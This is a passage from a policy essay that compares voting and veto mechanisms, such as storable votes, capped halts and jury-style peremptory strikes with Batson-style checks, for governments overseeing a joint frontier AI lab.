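The students in the experiment had advantages that governments would not have. They knew how likely each value was, and they could practise thirty times in an afternoon. A government would get one attempt a year and would have to estimate how often serious dangers arise.

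### Protecting a permanent minority

So far we have assumed that members' preferences vary at random, so everyone is sometimes in the majority. But in a joint lab, one group may consistently want to move faster than another. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) studies this kind of permanent division.

In one example, 55 citizens favour three proposals and 45 oppose them all. Each member of the larger group values the proposals at 3, 2 and 1, while each member of the smaller group values defeating them at 1, 2 and 3. Majority voting passes all three, even though the last proposal gives the larger group a total gain of 55 and the smaller group a total loss of 135.

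A working-paper version, *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005), notes that a unanimity rule would produce stalemate here. Unlimited halts would do the same. If the smaller group had one halt, it would stop the last proposal, which would be efficient. But it would also stop that proposal if the larger group valued it at 5 each, or 275 in total, because a halt doesn't depend on how much the others would lose. Under storable votes, the larger group could save votes to defend the proposal.

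How large a minority must be to win depends on whether the majority can coordinate. In the version tested in the laboratory, each voter has one regular vote on each of two proposals, plus two bonus votes, and so can cast at most three votes on one proposal. If the majority's members share priorities, they can each cast two votes on each proposal. A minority then cannot win unless it is at least two-thirds as large as the majority. If the majority's members have different priorities and act alone, some will be saving votes at any given time, and a minority more than a third as large can sometimes win. A single member facing eight opponents could not win in either case.

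The experiments used 167 students, mostly with a group of three voting against a group of two. Under majority voting, the minority would never have won. With storable votes, it won 22% to 26% of decisions when members of each group felt equally strongly about each decision, but only about 15% when strength of preference varied within the groups. Minority members earned 32% to 44% as much as majority members in the first case and 16% to 20% as much in the second. A cautious bloc of governments would therefore benefit from agreeing on which models worry it most.

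Storable votes gave the minority a real share of the decisions, but their effect on total welfare was mixed. When members' priorities matched, storable votes raised the surplus by an average of 2 percentage points over majority voting, less than the predicted 7. When priorities varied, the surplus fell by 10 points, close to the predicted fall of 9.

Minority members also had more to lose from poor timing. If a minority member with shared priorities always split its bonus votes evenly, it could expect to lose 50% of its payoff, compared with about 8% for a majority member that did the same. In the experiments, minority members concentrated their votes more than majority members did.

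### Later variants

Members use up the storable votes they cast even when they lose. A member could cast nine votes against a release, fail to stop it, and have nine fewer votes for later decisions. Macías (2024) removed this risk with a "pay as you win" rule. Voters commit votes to the alternatives they want, and the rule deducts only the votes cast for the winner. It then shares those votes equally among all voters, so the total number of votes never changes. The mechanism scored around 0.7 on a scale where 0 is random decisions and 1 is the best possible result, which was usually better than plain storable votes.

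Suppose nine members of a lab each have twelve votes, and one member stops a checkpoint by casting nine votes against the others' eight. The eight opponents keep their votes. The nine winning votes are shared among all nine members, one each, so the lone member has four votes left and the others have thirteen each. If the others then cast one vote each at every later checkpoint, the lone member gains 8/9 of a vote a month. In the long run, that member could stop about one checkpoint in ten.

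The simulations of the mechanism covered only two players. Readers of Macías's forum post, *Storable Votes with a Pay as you win mechanism*, pointed out that voters would still hold back votes when they expected their side to win anyway, and that a popular proposal could fail if too many did so. Another reader replied that holding back might not be bad, since it leaves the decision to those who care more about it. Macías said the whole point of the mechanism was to give victories to those who value them more, but he conceded that enough manipulation of the agenda can defeat any voting system.

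For a true halt right, deducting votes only from the winners changes nothing, because a halt always succeeds. Recirculating the votes matters more because it removes the year-end deadline, and with it the incentive to use up leftover votes in December. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes a similar system for sharing scarce resources. Users bid with tokens called karma, the highest bidders obtain the resource, and the system redistributes the karma they spend. Users' average stock of karma stays constant however long the system runs.

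Under quadratic voting, a better-known way to measure strength of preference, casting n votes on a decision uses n² credits, so each extra vote uses more credits than the last. *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (Casella and Sanchez, 2019) compared the two systems in two samples of Californians, using four initiatives prepared for the state's 2016 ballot. Quadratic voting produced more minority victories and higher average welfare, but also more cases in which the minority won although the majority had more at stake. A later version of the paper, *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2020), reports that both systems raised welfare and reduced inequality compared with majority voting.

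Quadratic voting would poorly suit a lone dissenter in a lab. To outvote eight members casting one vote each, the dissenter would need nine votes, which would take 81 credits. With twelve credits, it could cast only three votes on any one checkpoint.

*Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (2025) presents mechanisms for repeated decisions that guarantee each player (here, a lab member) a minimum payoff if it reports its preferences truthfully, even if all the others conspire to make its payoff as low as possible. In an example with three players, the guaranteed payoffs are about 3.67, 3.17 and 2.67 per round. Without side payments there is a further loss, but it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the loss per round is negligible over thousands of decisions, though perhaps not over twelve.

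### A storable vote can lose and a halt cannot

van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, show what difference it makes when nobody can outvote an objection. In their model of decisions by consensus, each member can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it. Each has a limit on how demanding a proposal it will let pass, and the lowest of these limits decides what the group can adopt. It makes no difference whether one member objects or eight do. With capped halts, the lowest limit among the members that still have a halt left would decide. Under storable votes, numbers matter at every checkpoint.

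A veto leaves room for compromise, because a proposer can ask for less. In a lab, the partners might offer a smaller training run or a more limited release to avoid a halt. But vetoes tend to favour existing arrangements. van Elteren and Kleshnina examined 366 proposals to Antarctic Treaty meetings, where any consultative party present can block a measure. The meetings adopted 80% of proposals to amend existing arrangements on first submission, but only 38% of proposals for new ones. Proposals for new arrangements may be more controversial, so the veto need not explain the whole gap.

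To compare the two systems for the nine-member lab, suppose each member receives twelve storable votes a year, one for each monthly checkpoint. The lab continues unless the votes to halt outnumber the votes to continue. Members that want to continue each cast one vote at every checkpoint, and those that want a halt concentrate theirs on fewer checkpoints.

| Members that want a halt | Votes needed per halt | Checkpoints they can stop with storable votes | Checkpoints they can stop with two halts each |
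|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 12 | 10 |

A lone member needs at least nine of its twelve votes to beat the other eight members, so it can win only once a year. Storable votes give a lone dissenter less power than two halts would, but they give a majority more, since five members could stop every checkpoint.

The comparison depends on members having equal stocks of votes. In Forethought's plan, the US would hold 52% of the votes and each of the other founders a little under 2%. If a small founder had twelve storable votes, the US would have about 333, or nearly 28 for each checkpoint, so the small founder could never win alone against US opposition. A halt right avoids this problem because its effect doesn't depend on a member's share of the votes.

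### Letting fewer votes stop the lab

A lab could keep storable votes but make halting easier by requiring only half as many votes to halt as to continue. If eight members each cast one vote to continue, four votes would be enough to stop the checkpoint. A lone member with twelve votes could stop three checkpoints a year, one more than with a budget of two halts. Two members together could stop six, and three could stop all twelve.

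If the requirement were lowered further, to a quarter, a lone member would need two votes to stop a checkpoint and could stop six. If a single vote to halt outweighed any number of votes to continue, each vote would work as a halt. A budget of two halts is therefore an extreme form of storable votes, in which each member has two votes and nobody can vote against a halt.

A lower requirement also helps members pool their evidence. Suppose, as before, that each of the nine members has a 40% chance of noticing that a model is dangerous and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe one. Suppose also that each member casts exactly one vote, based on what it has found.

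| Rule | Chance of halting a dangerous model | Chance of halting a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member can halt | 99% | 37% |
| Halting needs half as many votes as continuing (three of nine members) | 77% | 0.8% |
| Simple majority (five of nine members) | 27% | almost 0% |

The middle rule nearly eliminates false alarms and still catches about three-quarters of the dangerous models. These figures are too favourable if the members rely on the same tests, because members will tend to make the same mistakes. The figures also leave out saved votes, which would let one or two members with very strong evidence stop a model that the others had judged safe.

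Letting members save votes may make the group worse at pooling evidence. Casella's main results assume that members want different things, and she notes that the results may change if members want the same thing but have different information. Piketty argued that in such cases a market for votes does worse than simple majority voting, because people with weak evidence abstain and the group never learns what they know. Casella leaves open whether this also applies to storable votes. In a lab, several governments might each find a slightly troubling result and save their votes for something worse, even though their combined findings might have justified a halt.

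One reason to give votes to halt extra weight is that votes reflect only what the members themselves stand to gain or lose, while a dangerous release could also harm countries outside the lab, which have no votes. The extra weight would partly correct for this, but it would apply equally to votes to halt on a pretext.

### When the other members save votes too

The calculations above assume that members who want to continue always cast one vote each. They would do better to save votes for the checkpoints that matter most to them. The eight opponents of a lone dissenter have 96 votes in total. Under the simple majority rule, twelve votes are enough to protect a checkpoint even if the dissenter spends every vote on it. The eight could therefore fully protect eight checkpoints, but they would have no votes left for the other four, and the dissenter could stop each of those with a single vote.

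If halting needs only half as many votes as continuing, protecting a checkpoint takes 25 votes. The eight could fully protect only three checkpoints, with 21 votes left over. Even if they spread these evenly over the other nine, the dissenter could stop all nine with twelve votes. The eight would do better to adjust their defence during the year. For example, once the dissenter had used nine votes, seven votes would be enough to protect a later checkpoint.

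This is similar to the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields and the larger force at each one wins it. Casella, Laslier and Macé applied the comparison to voting in *Democracy for Polarized Committees: The Tale of Blotto's Lieutenants* (2017). Each side has an advantage where it is strong and the enemy is weak, so each tries to be unpredictable. A dissenting government would therefore have a reason to hide which models worry it, although the lab would be safer if the government shared its concerns early.

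The ability to reply can still prevent the bad outcome in the earlier example of member A. With one halt left, A ignored a worrying cyberattack result in October so that it could delay a safe but commercially important release in December. Suppose A has twelve storable votes instead. In October the other eight members have little at stake and cast one vote each, so A can stop the training run with nine. In December they are eager for the release and cast two votes each, so A's twelve votes cannot beat their sixteen. If A foresees this, it has no reason to save its votes for a pretextual halt in December and uses them for the justified one in October.

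If halting needed only half as many votes, A could stop both checkpoints, using four votes in October and eight in December. The pretextual halt would then be possible again.

The good result under simple majority depends on the others caring little about the October checkpoint. In the minority model, how strongly one group feels about a decision is independent of how strongly the other does. That independence is doubtful for frontier AI, because the same new capability can make a model both more dangerous and more valuable. If the other eight had cast two votes each in October, A could not have stopped the training run, however good its evidence. Storable votes protect a worried member best when its partners have little to lose from waiting, while a halt right protects it however much they have to lose.

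## Peremptory challenges: a limited number of strikes without reasons

For centuries, courts have allowed a limited number of unexplained vetoes, whereas storable votes have hardly been used outside laboratory experiments. *Modeling the Effects of Peremptory Challenges on Jury Selection and Jury Verdicts* (Ford, 2010) traces peremptory challenges to the first English jury trials in the 1100s.

American courts fill a jury in three steps. First, the judge or the lawyers question a random group of citizens. Either side can then ask the judge to remove candidates who are biased or unqualified. Lawyers may make any number of these *challenges for cause*, but the judge must agree to each one. Finally, each side may strike a fixed number of the remaining candidates without giving a reason, although courts forbid strikes based on race, ethnicity or gender.

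The table shows the federal limits. The criminal figures come from OpenJurist's *18 USC Appendix Rule 24* and the civil figure from a report for Congress by Berris (2022), *Batson v. Kentucky and Federal Peremptory Challenge Law*.

| Type of federal trial | Government's strikes | Defence's strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal, government seeks the death penalty | 20 | 20 |
| Criminal, possible sentence of more than a year | 6 | 10 |
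| Criminal, lesser offence | 3 | 3 |
| Civil | 3 per party | 3 per party |

If the court also chooses alternate jurors, each side gets one to three extra strikes, which it can use only on alternates. State limits range from one strike to twenty-five, and forty states always give both sides the same number. Ford reports that trial judges often grant strikes beyond the limit, and that lawyers seldom object to getting more chances to shape the jury.

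### Why the parties need not explain a strike

The usual defence of strikes is that a lawyer may sense bias in a potential juror but be unable to prove it to a judge. If each side removes the people it fears most, the remaining jurors should be fairly moderate. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone added that strikes give a defendant confidence in the jury, and that not giving reasons avoids offending jurors. A government might value not having to explain itself even more than a defendant does, because its reason for a halt could rest on secret intelligence or amount to an accusation against a partner.

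Leshem, in *Jury Selection as Election*, argues that impartiality cannot explain why the number of strikes rises with the possible punishment, or why some courts give defendants more strikes than prosecutors. Leshem compares strikes to votes in an election. A trial has coercive power over the defendant, and that power is more legitimate if the defendant has had a say in who exercises it. Like voters, defendants don't have to explain their choices, and a harsher punishment calls for a larger say. On this view prosecutors should have no strikes, since the state is not subject to the power it exercises. Roberts (2015), in *Asymmetry as Fairness*, also defends giving the two sides unequal numbers of strikes.

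In a joint lab, Leshem's argument would favour the members that are subject to decisions they cannot control. Under Forethought's plan, a founder with 2% of the votes would have a strong claim to a halt right, while the US would have a weak one because it could already stop a training run in an ordinary vote with its 52%.

### Choosing jurors one at a time

In many courtrooms, lawyers must accept or strike a candidate before they know who will come next. *Optimal Jury Selection* (Brams and Davis, 1978) models this as a game. Both sides can estimate each candidate's probability of voting to convict, which the prosecution wants to be high and the defence wants to be low. The best decision depends on that probability, the distribution of probabilities in the population, the number of seats still to fill and the number of strikes each side has left.

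The solution is a pair of thresholds, which Moro and Van der Linden (2021) explain in *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation*. The defence strikes any candidate above the higher threshold, the prosecution strikes any candidate below the lower one, and both accept those in between. Both thresholds shift whenever either side uses a strike.

*Optimal Peremptory Challenges in Trials by Juries* (Roth, Kadane and DeGroot, 1976) includes a case small enough to solve by hand. The court needs one juror, each side has one strike, and each candidate's probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. At most three candidates can come up, because the third takes the seat if each side has struck one.

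As with the halt thresholds, we work backwards from the end. Once both sides have used their strikes, the next candidate takes the seat, and the expected probability of conviction is 1/2. If only the prosecution has a strike left, it should reject anyone below 1/2. Half the time it accepts a candidate, and these candidates average 3/4. Otherwise it strikes and gets a random replacement, who averages 1/2. The expected probability is therefore 5/8. By the same reasoning, it is 3/8 if only the defence has a strike left.

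If the prosecution strikes the first candidate, only the defence will have a strike left, and the prosecution can expect 3/8. It should therefore strike only a candidate below 3/8. The defence should strike only one above 5/8.

The prosecution would strike a candidate with a probability of 0.45 if the defence had no strikes. If the defence still has one, the prosecution should accept the candidate, because striking would leave the defence as the only side able to reject the next one. A side weighing whether to use a strike or save it must therefore consider what its opponent can do afterwards, which a member deciding alone about its halts did not have to do.

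Moro and Van der Linden note that a side with few strikes left may accept a mildly hostile juror to save a strike for a very hostile one who might appear later.

### Seeing every candidate before striking

Other courts use the *struck jury* method, in which the lawyers question all the candidates before either side strikes anyone. According to U.S. Courts, in long federal selections the court assembles the qualified pool first and the lawyers make their strikes on the last day.

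When no unknown candidates remain, neither side has a reason to save strikes. With three candidates for one seat and one strike per side, the prosecution strikes the candidate least likely to convict and the defence strikes the one most likely to, so the middle candidate gets the seat.

The difference matters most for extreme candidates. In the small case above, a randomly chosen juror has a 10% chance of having a conviction probability below 0.1. Strikes made one at a time lower this to 7.5%, and strikes made with all three candidates in view lower it to 2.8%.

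Moro and Van der Linden found a larger gap when they simulated juries of twelve with six strikes for each side. The tenth of the population least inclined to convict had at least one member on more than 70% of random juries, on 27% to 29% of juries whose members were chosen one at a time, and on fewer than 1% of juries chosen by the struck jury method.

Better information also makes it easier to remove a minority whose views stand out. When a minority made up 10% of the population and disagreed sharply with the majority, only 2.3% of juries chosen by the struck jury method included any of its members, compared with 17.1% of those chosen one at a time.

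A lab could copy the struck jury method by grouping its decisions. Suppose the lab in the running example took its twelve decisions at two meetings a year, with six models open to inspection at each. A member with two halts would then collect a total stake of about 1.74 a year, compared with 1.68 when it decides month by month and 1.77 with perfect foresight. But some models would have to wait five months for a decision, far longer than the two halts would have delayed them. A training run in progress could not wait at all. Grouping makes more sense when the lab has several models ready at the same time.

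### Going first and giving strikes away

If both sides see a candidate the same way, they never both want to strike that candidate. If their opinions differ, each may believe that the candidate favours the other. Roth and colleagues showed that each side then does at least as well by deciding first as by deciding second, because it can accept a candidate it dislikes, knowing that the other side will have to use a strike.

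The advantage of going first is small. Suppose the two sides' opinions are unrelated, and there is again one seat and one strike each. Both sides dislike the first candidate a quarter of the time. In those cases, the probability of conviction is 5/8 if the defence uses its strike, but 1/2 if the prosecution has to use its own. Going first therefore improves a side's chance of getting the verdict it wants by a quarter of 1/8, or 1/32, which is about three percentage points.

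In *Optimal Challenges for Selection*, DeGroot and Kadane (1980) extended the model to more general preferences over the final group. They proved that going first is never a disadvantage in an important class of cases they call regular.

When two governments both want a halt, each would rather the other used one of its limited halts, just as two lawyers who both dislike a candidate would each rather the other used a strike. If the lab asks members in a fixed order, a member that speaks early can decline and leave the halt to a later one.

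In a very simple model of jury selection, a side can gain by giving a strike to its opponent, as Kadane and Stone (1999) proved in *The donation paradox for peremptory challenges*. This cannot happen when the two sides agree about every candidate and want opposite verdicts, because the side that receives the extra strike can ignore it and do no worse than before.

When the two sides disagree about whom a candidate favours, an extra strike may remove someone both dislike. Suppose both sides find half of all candidates acceptable, and each believes the other half favour its opponent. If the defence has the only strike, a distrusted candidate gets the seat a quarter of the time. If the prosecution also receives a strike, this falls to an eighth, and both sides are better off. Likewise, a government that has used all its halts could benefit if a partner with similar worries received another one.

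Van der Linden (2018), in *Bounded Rationality and the Choice of Jury Selection Procedures*, argues that complex procedures give an unfair advantage to the party that is better at strategy. He measures complexity by how many steps of reasoning about the opponent a party needs to find its best move. His doctoral thesis, *Strategic Simplicity in Jury Selection, Committee Selection, and Matching* (2017), found that procedures in which the sides take turns tend to be simpler than those in which they strike simultaneously, because simultaneous moves force each side to guess what the other is doing. Governments differ at least as much as lawyers in how many analysts they can assign to such a problem. A lab with small members would therefore do better to let its members announce halts in turn, even though this slightly favors those that speak first.

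### What strikes do to juries and verdicts

Removing the extremes from both ends does not leave a balanced sample of the population. Suppose three-quarters of potential jurors lean towards conviction. If three candidates are considered for one seat, and each side sees all three and strikes one, the remaining juror leans towards conviction whenever at least two of the three do, which happens 84% of the time.

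Ford found the same pull towards the majority view in formal models of full juries. If the population leans towards conviction, as he says the evidence usually suggests, strikes make convictions more likely. The effect grows when lawyers know more about the candidates. It is also likely to be strongest in the most serious cases, because almost every state allows more strikes for more serious crimes.

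Flanagan (2015), in *Peremptory Challenges and Jury Selection*, showed that under the two most common procedures, strikes make it more likely that every juror comes from the same side of the spectrum, even though they remove the most extreme candidates. For example, a court might have two seats to fill, four candidates and one strike for each party. Two jurors drawn at random would fall on the same side of the population's midpoint half the time. If each party instead strikes the candidate it likes least, the middle two remain, and they fall on the same side 62.5% of the time because they tend to resemble each other. Flanagan also proved that no strike procedure can unambiguously make one-sided juries less likely.

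Similar jurors agree more easily. Schwartz and Schwartz (1996) argue that strikes help juries reach the unanimous verdicts that most criminal trials require, but make the juries unrepresentative.

How strikes affect a minority depends on where its views lie. Huey (2024), in *Institutional Design of Criminal Justice Processes*, modelled a majority split into two camps and a minority whose members all think alike. If the minority's views lie between the two camps, it gets more than its proportional share of seats, because each side uses its strike on the camp it fears. If the minority is more extreme than either camp, it gets less than its proportional share.

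A minority candidate can influence the outcome without getting a seat. Suppose there are three candidates for one seat: a minority member who leans strongly towards acquittal, a majority member who leans towards acquittal, and a majority member who leans towards conviction. If the prosecution strikes the minority member, the defence can then strike the one who leans towards conviction, and the remaining candidate gets the seat. Huey found signs of this in jury records from one Mississippi court district, where seated White jurors had given fewer pro-prosecution answers during questioning than White candidates in general.

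Kostyshak and Sukhatme (2025), in *Down to the Last Strike*, studied what happens when a side uses all its strikes. In 567 criminal cases in a large Florida county between 2015 and 2017, the defence used every strike 31.1% of the time and the prosecution 17.1%. The study compares defendants who used all their strikes with those who stopped one short, assuming the two groups differ mainly by chance. Those who ran out were more likely to be convicted. Black defendants account for the difference, with an increase of about 19 percentage points.

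Defendants run out of strikes when the draw has given them an unusually hostile group. Poor timing is not the reason, because Florida lawyers question all the candidates before they strike anyone. The study is therefore evidence that parties tend to reach a cap on vetoes when they most need another. Kostyshak and Sukhatme suggest that more strikes for both sides could make verdicts depend less on luck.

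### How far the comparison with halts holds

When a lawyer strikes a juror, someone else takes the seat and the trial goes ahead, so the lawyer can estimate the value of a strike by comparing the candidate with a typical replacement. After a fourteen-day halt, the lab returns to the same model, so the halt is useful only if the lab has found the problem by then or the worried member has persuaded its partners.

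Because halting brings in no replacement, a member that gains from delay also has less reason than a trial lawyer to leave a halt unused. In the Florida cases, the defence left at least one strike unused about two-thirds of the time. Lawyers there know who is next in line, and striking an acceptable juror could bring in a worse one. The member runs no such risk by using a leftover halt in December.

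Strikes by opposing sides can also offset each other. *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009), a study of 277 civil trials, found that the use of strikes varied with jurors' race and ethnicity, but that the two sides' strikes cancelled out and had no overall effect on the make-up of the juries. Halts can't offset each other, because no member can use one to speed the lab up. The finding that strikes favour the middle of the population therefore doesn't apply to halts.

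Jury selection is also more predictable. The models assume that both sides know how opinions vary in the population, and lawyers can learn something about this from earlier trials. They also know how many seats remain, and selection ends within days or weeks. Even so, Ford cites studies showing that lawyers are remarkably bad at choosing whom to strike. Governments have no similar record to learn from. They could still be more selective while many decisions remain, but they could not calculate the thresholds with much confidence.

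The most important difference is that a defendant with no strikes left can still ask the judge to remove a juror who admits to bias. In the Florida cases, judges removed about 36% of all candidates for cause or hardship, some of them at a lawyer's request, while the two sides' strikes removed about 21%. Most removals therefore didn't count against either side's limit. Berris notes that the Supreme Court regards strikes as an aid to getting an impartial jury and that the Constitution doesn't guarantee them.

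In a joint lab, a halt may be a worried member's only safeguard. A cap on unexplained halts would be much safer if members could also demand halts for cause, without limit, whenever a model met agreed danger criteria. The responsible scaling policy in Forethought's draft treaty could supply these criteria. Members could then save their unexplained halts for suspicions they cannot prove, as lawyers do with peremptory strikes. But the nine governments would first need a judge they all accept, as they would for any limit on the grounds for a halt.

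## The Batson rule: detecting a forbidden motive behind an unexplained strike

A lawyer who doesn't have to explain a strike can use it for a reason the law forbids. The best-known attempt to catch such strikes is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), which bars prosecutors from removing jurors because of their race. A joint lab would face a similar problem if a member hid its real reason for a halt.

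The case began when a Kentucky prosecutor struck all four Black potential jurors at the trial of a Black man accused of burglary. The defence objected, and the judge replied that the parties could "strike anybody they want to". An all-white jury convicted the man.

Since 1965, courts had presumed that prosecutors used their strikes properly. A defendant could overcome this presumption only by showing that prosecutors had removed Black jurors in case after case. That meant tracing the race of defendants, candidates and jurors through many old trials, and some courts kept no record of jurors' race. The U.S. Supreme Court called this requirement a "crippling burden of proof" and ruled that a defendant could rely on the events of his own trial alone.

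### The three steps

First, the defendant must point to facts that suggest a racial motive, which lawyers call making a *prima facie* case. A pattern of strikes against Black candidates may be enough, and so may the prosecutor's questions or remarks.

The prosecutor must then give a race-neutral reason related to the case. The reason need not be strong enough to justify removing the candidate for cause, but the prosecutor can't simply deny bias or argue that Black jurors would side with a Black defendant.

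Finally, the judge decides whether the stated reason was the real one or a pretext. The burden of proof stays with the defendant throughout. A lawyer must give a reason only after the other side has raised a plausible suspicion, so most strikes remain unexplained.

Later rulings, which Berris summarises, extended the rule to strikes based on ethnicity or gender, to civil trials and to strikes by the defence. The 1986 ruling let trial courts choose the remedy. A judge who finds a violation can reinstate the struck juror or restart selection with new candidates.

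Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the ruling but predicted that it would not end discrimination. Where only one or two Black candidates remained, a prosecutor could strike them without creating enough of a pattern for the first step. Neutral reasons were also easy to invent. In two of Marshall's examples, a prosecutor could say that a juror had a son about the defendant's age or "never cracked a smile". A prosecutor might even sincerely see a Black candidate as sullen when he would not have seen a white one that way. Marshall wanted to abolish strikes in criminal trials. The majority answered that it had no reason to expect prosecutors and judges to neglect their duties.

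### Accepting implausible reasons

The neutral reason given at the second step need not be persuasive or even plausible, provided it is not itself discriminatory. The U.S. Supreme Court held this in *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), which arose from a Missouri robbery trial. The prosecutor had struck two Black men and said of one that he had long, unkempt hair, a moustache and a beard. A federal appeals court found this reason inadequate because hair has no bearing on a person's ability to serve as a juror, but the Supreme Court reversed. At the third step, the judge must decide whether the reason was genuine, and may treat its implausibility as evidence that it was not.

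Accepting any neutral reason has some logic, since requiring good reasons would turn strikes into challenges for cause. But it also makes a false reason very easy to give. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, asked why "the juror had a beard" should be acceptable when "I had a hunch" was not. He quoted Missouri's highest court, which had warned that accepting any neutral explanation would make the rule a charade.

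The 2021 Georgia trial over the killing of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man, illustrates the problem. According to a press report that Berris cites, the defence struck all but one of the dozen Black people in the final pool. The judge said there appeared to be intentional discrimination, but he let the strikes stand because the defence lawyers had given race-neutral reasons. The nearly all-white jury convicted all three defendants, who were white.

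### Comparing the jurors a lawyer struck with those the lawyer accepted

If nearly any reason passes the second step, the outcome depends on whether the judge can recognise a false one. The most useful method for doing so comes from *Miller-El v. Dretke*, a 2005 U.S. Supreme Court decision about a murder trial in Dallas County, Texas. Of the 108 prospective jurors, 20 were Black. Nine of them were excused for cause or by agreement, and the prosecutors struck ten of the other eleven.

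The U.S. Supreme Court considered these numbers remarkable but found side-by-side comparisons of candidates more powerful. If a prosecutor says he struck a Black candidate for having doubts about the death penalty, but he accepted a white candidate with the same doubts, that is evidence that the doubts were not the real reason.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019) shows how much evidence a strong Batson case can contain. Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers, a Black man, six times for the same four murders, with the same lead prosecutor each time.

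| Trial | Black candidates left after removals for cause | Strikes the prosecutor used on them | Black jurors seated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Conviction, later reversed |
| 2 | 5 | 5, one of which the judge blocked | 1 | Conviction, later reversed |
| 3 | 16 | 15 | 1 | Conviction, later reversed |
| 4 | 16 | 11 | 5 | No verdict |
| 5 | Unknown | Unknown | 3 | No verdict |
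| 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | Conviction, reversed in 2019 |

In Flowers's trials, the prosecutor struck, or tried to strike, 41 of the 42 Black candidates he could have struck. That total excludes six others, one in the third trial and five in the fourth, who remained after he ran out of strikes. In the third trial, the judge rejected Flowers's objection under the Batson rule, but the cap on strikes still allowed the only Black juror to be seated, without anyone having to prove a motive.

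At the sixth trial, the prosecutor put 145 questions to the five Black candidates he struck and only 12 to the eleven white jurors who served. Such lopsided questioning can produce excuses for a strike, since a lawyer who asks one person 29 questions will probably find something to object to. It also leaves little information about the white jurors for comparison.

The prosecutor said he struck one of the five, Carolyn Wright, partly because she knew several defence witnesses. She had some connection to 34 people involved in the case. He accepted three white candidates who knew 31, 27 and 18 of them, and he didn't question any of the three individually about those connections. He also wrongly claimed that Wright had worked with Flowers's sister.

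The U.S. Supreme Court found that these facts together showed that a racial motive had played a substantial part in the strike against Wright. It did not decide whether any one of them would have been enough. Under the ruling, the jurors being compared need not be identical. Accepting one Black juror also does not clear a prosecutor, because he may have done so to hide a pattern.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided the latest case, *Pitchford v. Cain*, by five votes to four on 28 May 2026. A Mississippi prosecutor had struck four of five Black candidates, giving reasons such as a late return from a break and a brother's criminal record. The trial judge accepted each reason as neutral, but never gave the defence a proper chance to argue that the reasons were pretexts and never decided whether they were. A state court then held that the defence had given up the argument by not making it.

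The U.S. Supreme Court found that conclusion unreasonable. It sent the case back to the lower courts, more than twenty years after the crime, without ruling on whether the prosecutor had discriminated. The majority noted that comparing jurors is often the only way to prove pretext at the third step. The dissent argued that Pitchford's lawyers had relied on numbers alone during jury selection and had compared jurors only in one sentence of a later motion.

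### How well the rule works

*The Use of Peremptory Challenges in Capital Murder Trials* (Baldus and colleagues, 2001) provides the most detailed early evidence. It covers strikes in 317 Philadelphia cases, as Kostyshak and Sukhatme note. Prosecutors struck 51% of Black jury candidates and 26% of the others, while defence lawyers struck 26% of Black candidates and 54% of the others. The trials ran from 1981 to 1997, and prosecutors' race-based strikes declined by only 2% after the 1986 Batson ruling.

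The gap in strike rates doesn't prove a racial motive in any one case, because race may correlate with opinions that lawyers can lawfully consider, such as doubts about the death penalty. But if race had been driving many strikes and the rule had deterred them, the gap should have narrowed much more than it did. Justice Stephen Breyer cited these figures in 2005 when he argued, as Berris reports, that the Court should reconsider both the test and the system of strikes.

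Batson appeals seldom succeed. *Whitewashing the Jury Box* (Semel et al., 2020) reviewed 683 decisions by California's Courts of Appeal from 2006 to 2018, and the court found a violation in 18 of them (2.6%). *Thirty Years of Disappointment* (Pollitt and Warren, 2016) examined 114 North Carolina appeals, and the court never found discrimination against a minority juror once the prosecutor had given a reason.

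These rates are low partly because appeal courts defer to the trial judge, who watched the lawyers and candidates in person, and overturn a finding only if it is clearly wrong. Defence lawyers also have reason to raise weak claims on appeal, while objections that succeed at trial may never reach an appeal court. A low success rate alone can't show how many violations judges miss, but together with the Philadelphia figures it suggests that a lawyer who gives a neutral reason runs little risk.

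### Dropping the search for intent, or dropping strikes

Under a rule Washington State adopted in 2018, a judge must refuse a strike if an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor in it, even if the judge doesn't find that the lawyer meant to discriminate. The rule also presumes that certain common reasons are invalid, such as that a candidate distrusts the police or lives in a high-crime area. A lawyer can cite a candidate's inattentiveness as a reason only if the judge or the other side noticed it too.

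California has applied a similar law to criminal trials since 2022. It requires a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable person would see race or another protected trait as a factor. The law defines this as more than a mere possibility but less than more likely than not.

Both rules address Marshall's worries about invented reasons and self-deception. A judge can refuse a strike without calling the lawyer a liar, even if the lawyer sincerely believes they were neutral. However, judges will also refuse some innocent strikes.

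Other places have abolished strikes. England cut the defence's allowance from seven to three in 1977 and abolished it in a 1988 act, although prosecutors can still ask a juror to "stand by". Canada ended strikes for both sides in 2019, after a jury with no visibly Indigenous members acquitted a white farmer of killing Colten Boushie, a young Cree man. Arizona's highest court ordered their abolition in 2021.

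Good before-and-after evidence on these reforms is scarce. Abolishing peremptory challenges prevents discriminatory strikes, but it leaves all removals to the judge, and its effect on the fairness of verdicts is less clear.

A serious argument for keeping strikes is that a Black defendant may need protection against unprovable bias more than most defendants do. Kostyshak and Sukhatme found a higher conviction rate among Black defendants who ran out of strikes, which supports allowing more strikes rather than abolishing them. But their study doesn't test the Batson rule, because it measures the effect of chance in the draw of jurors, not the motives behind strikes.

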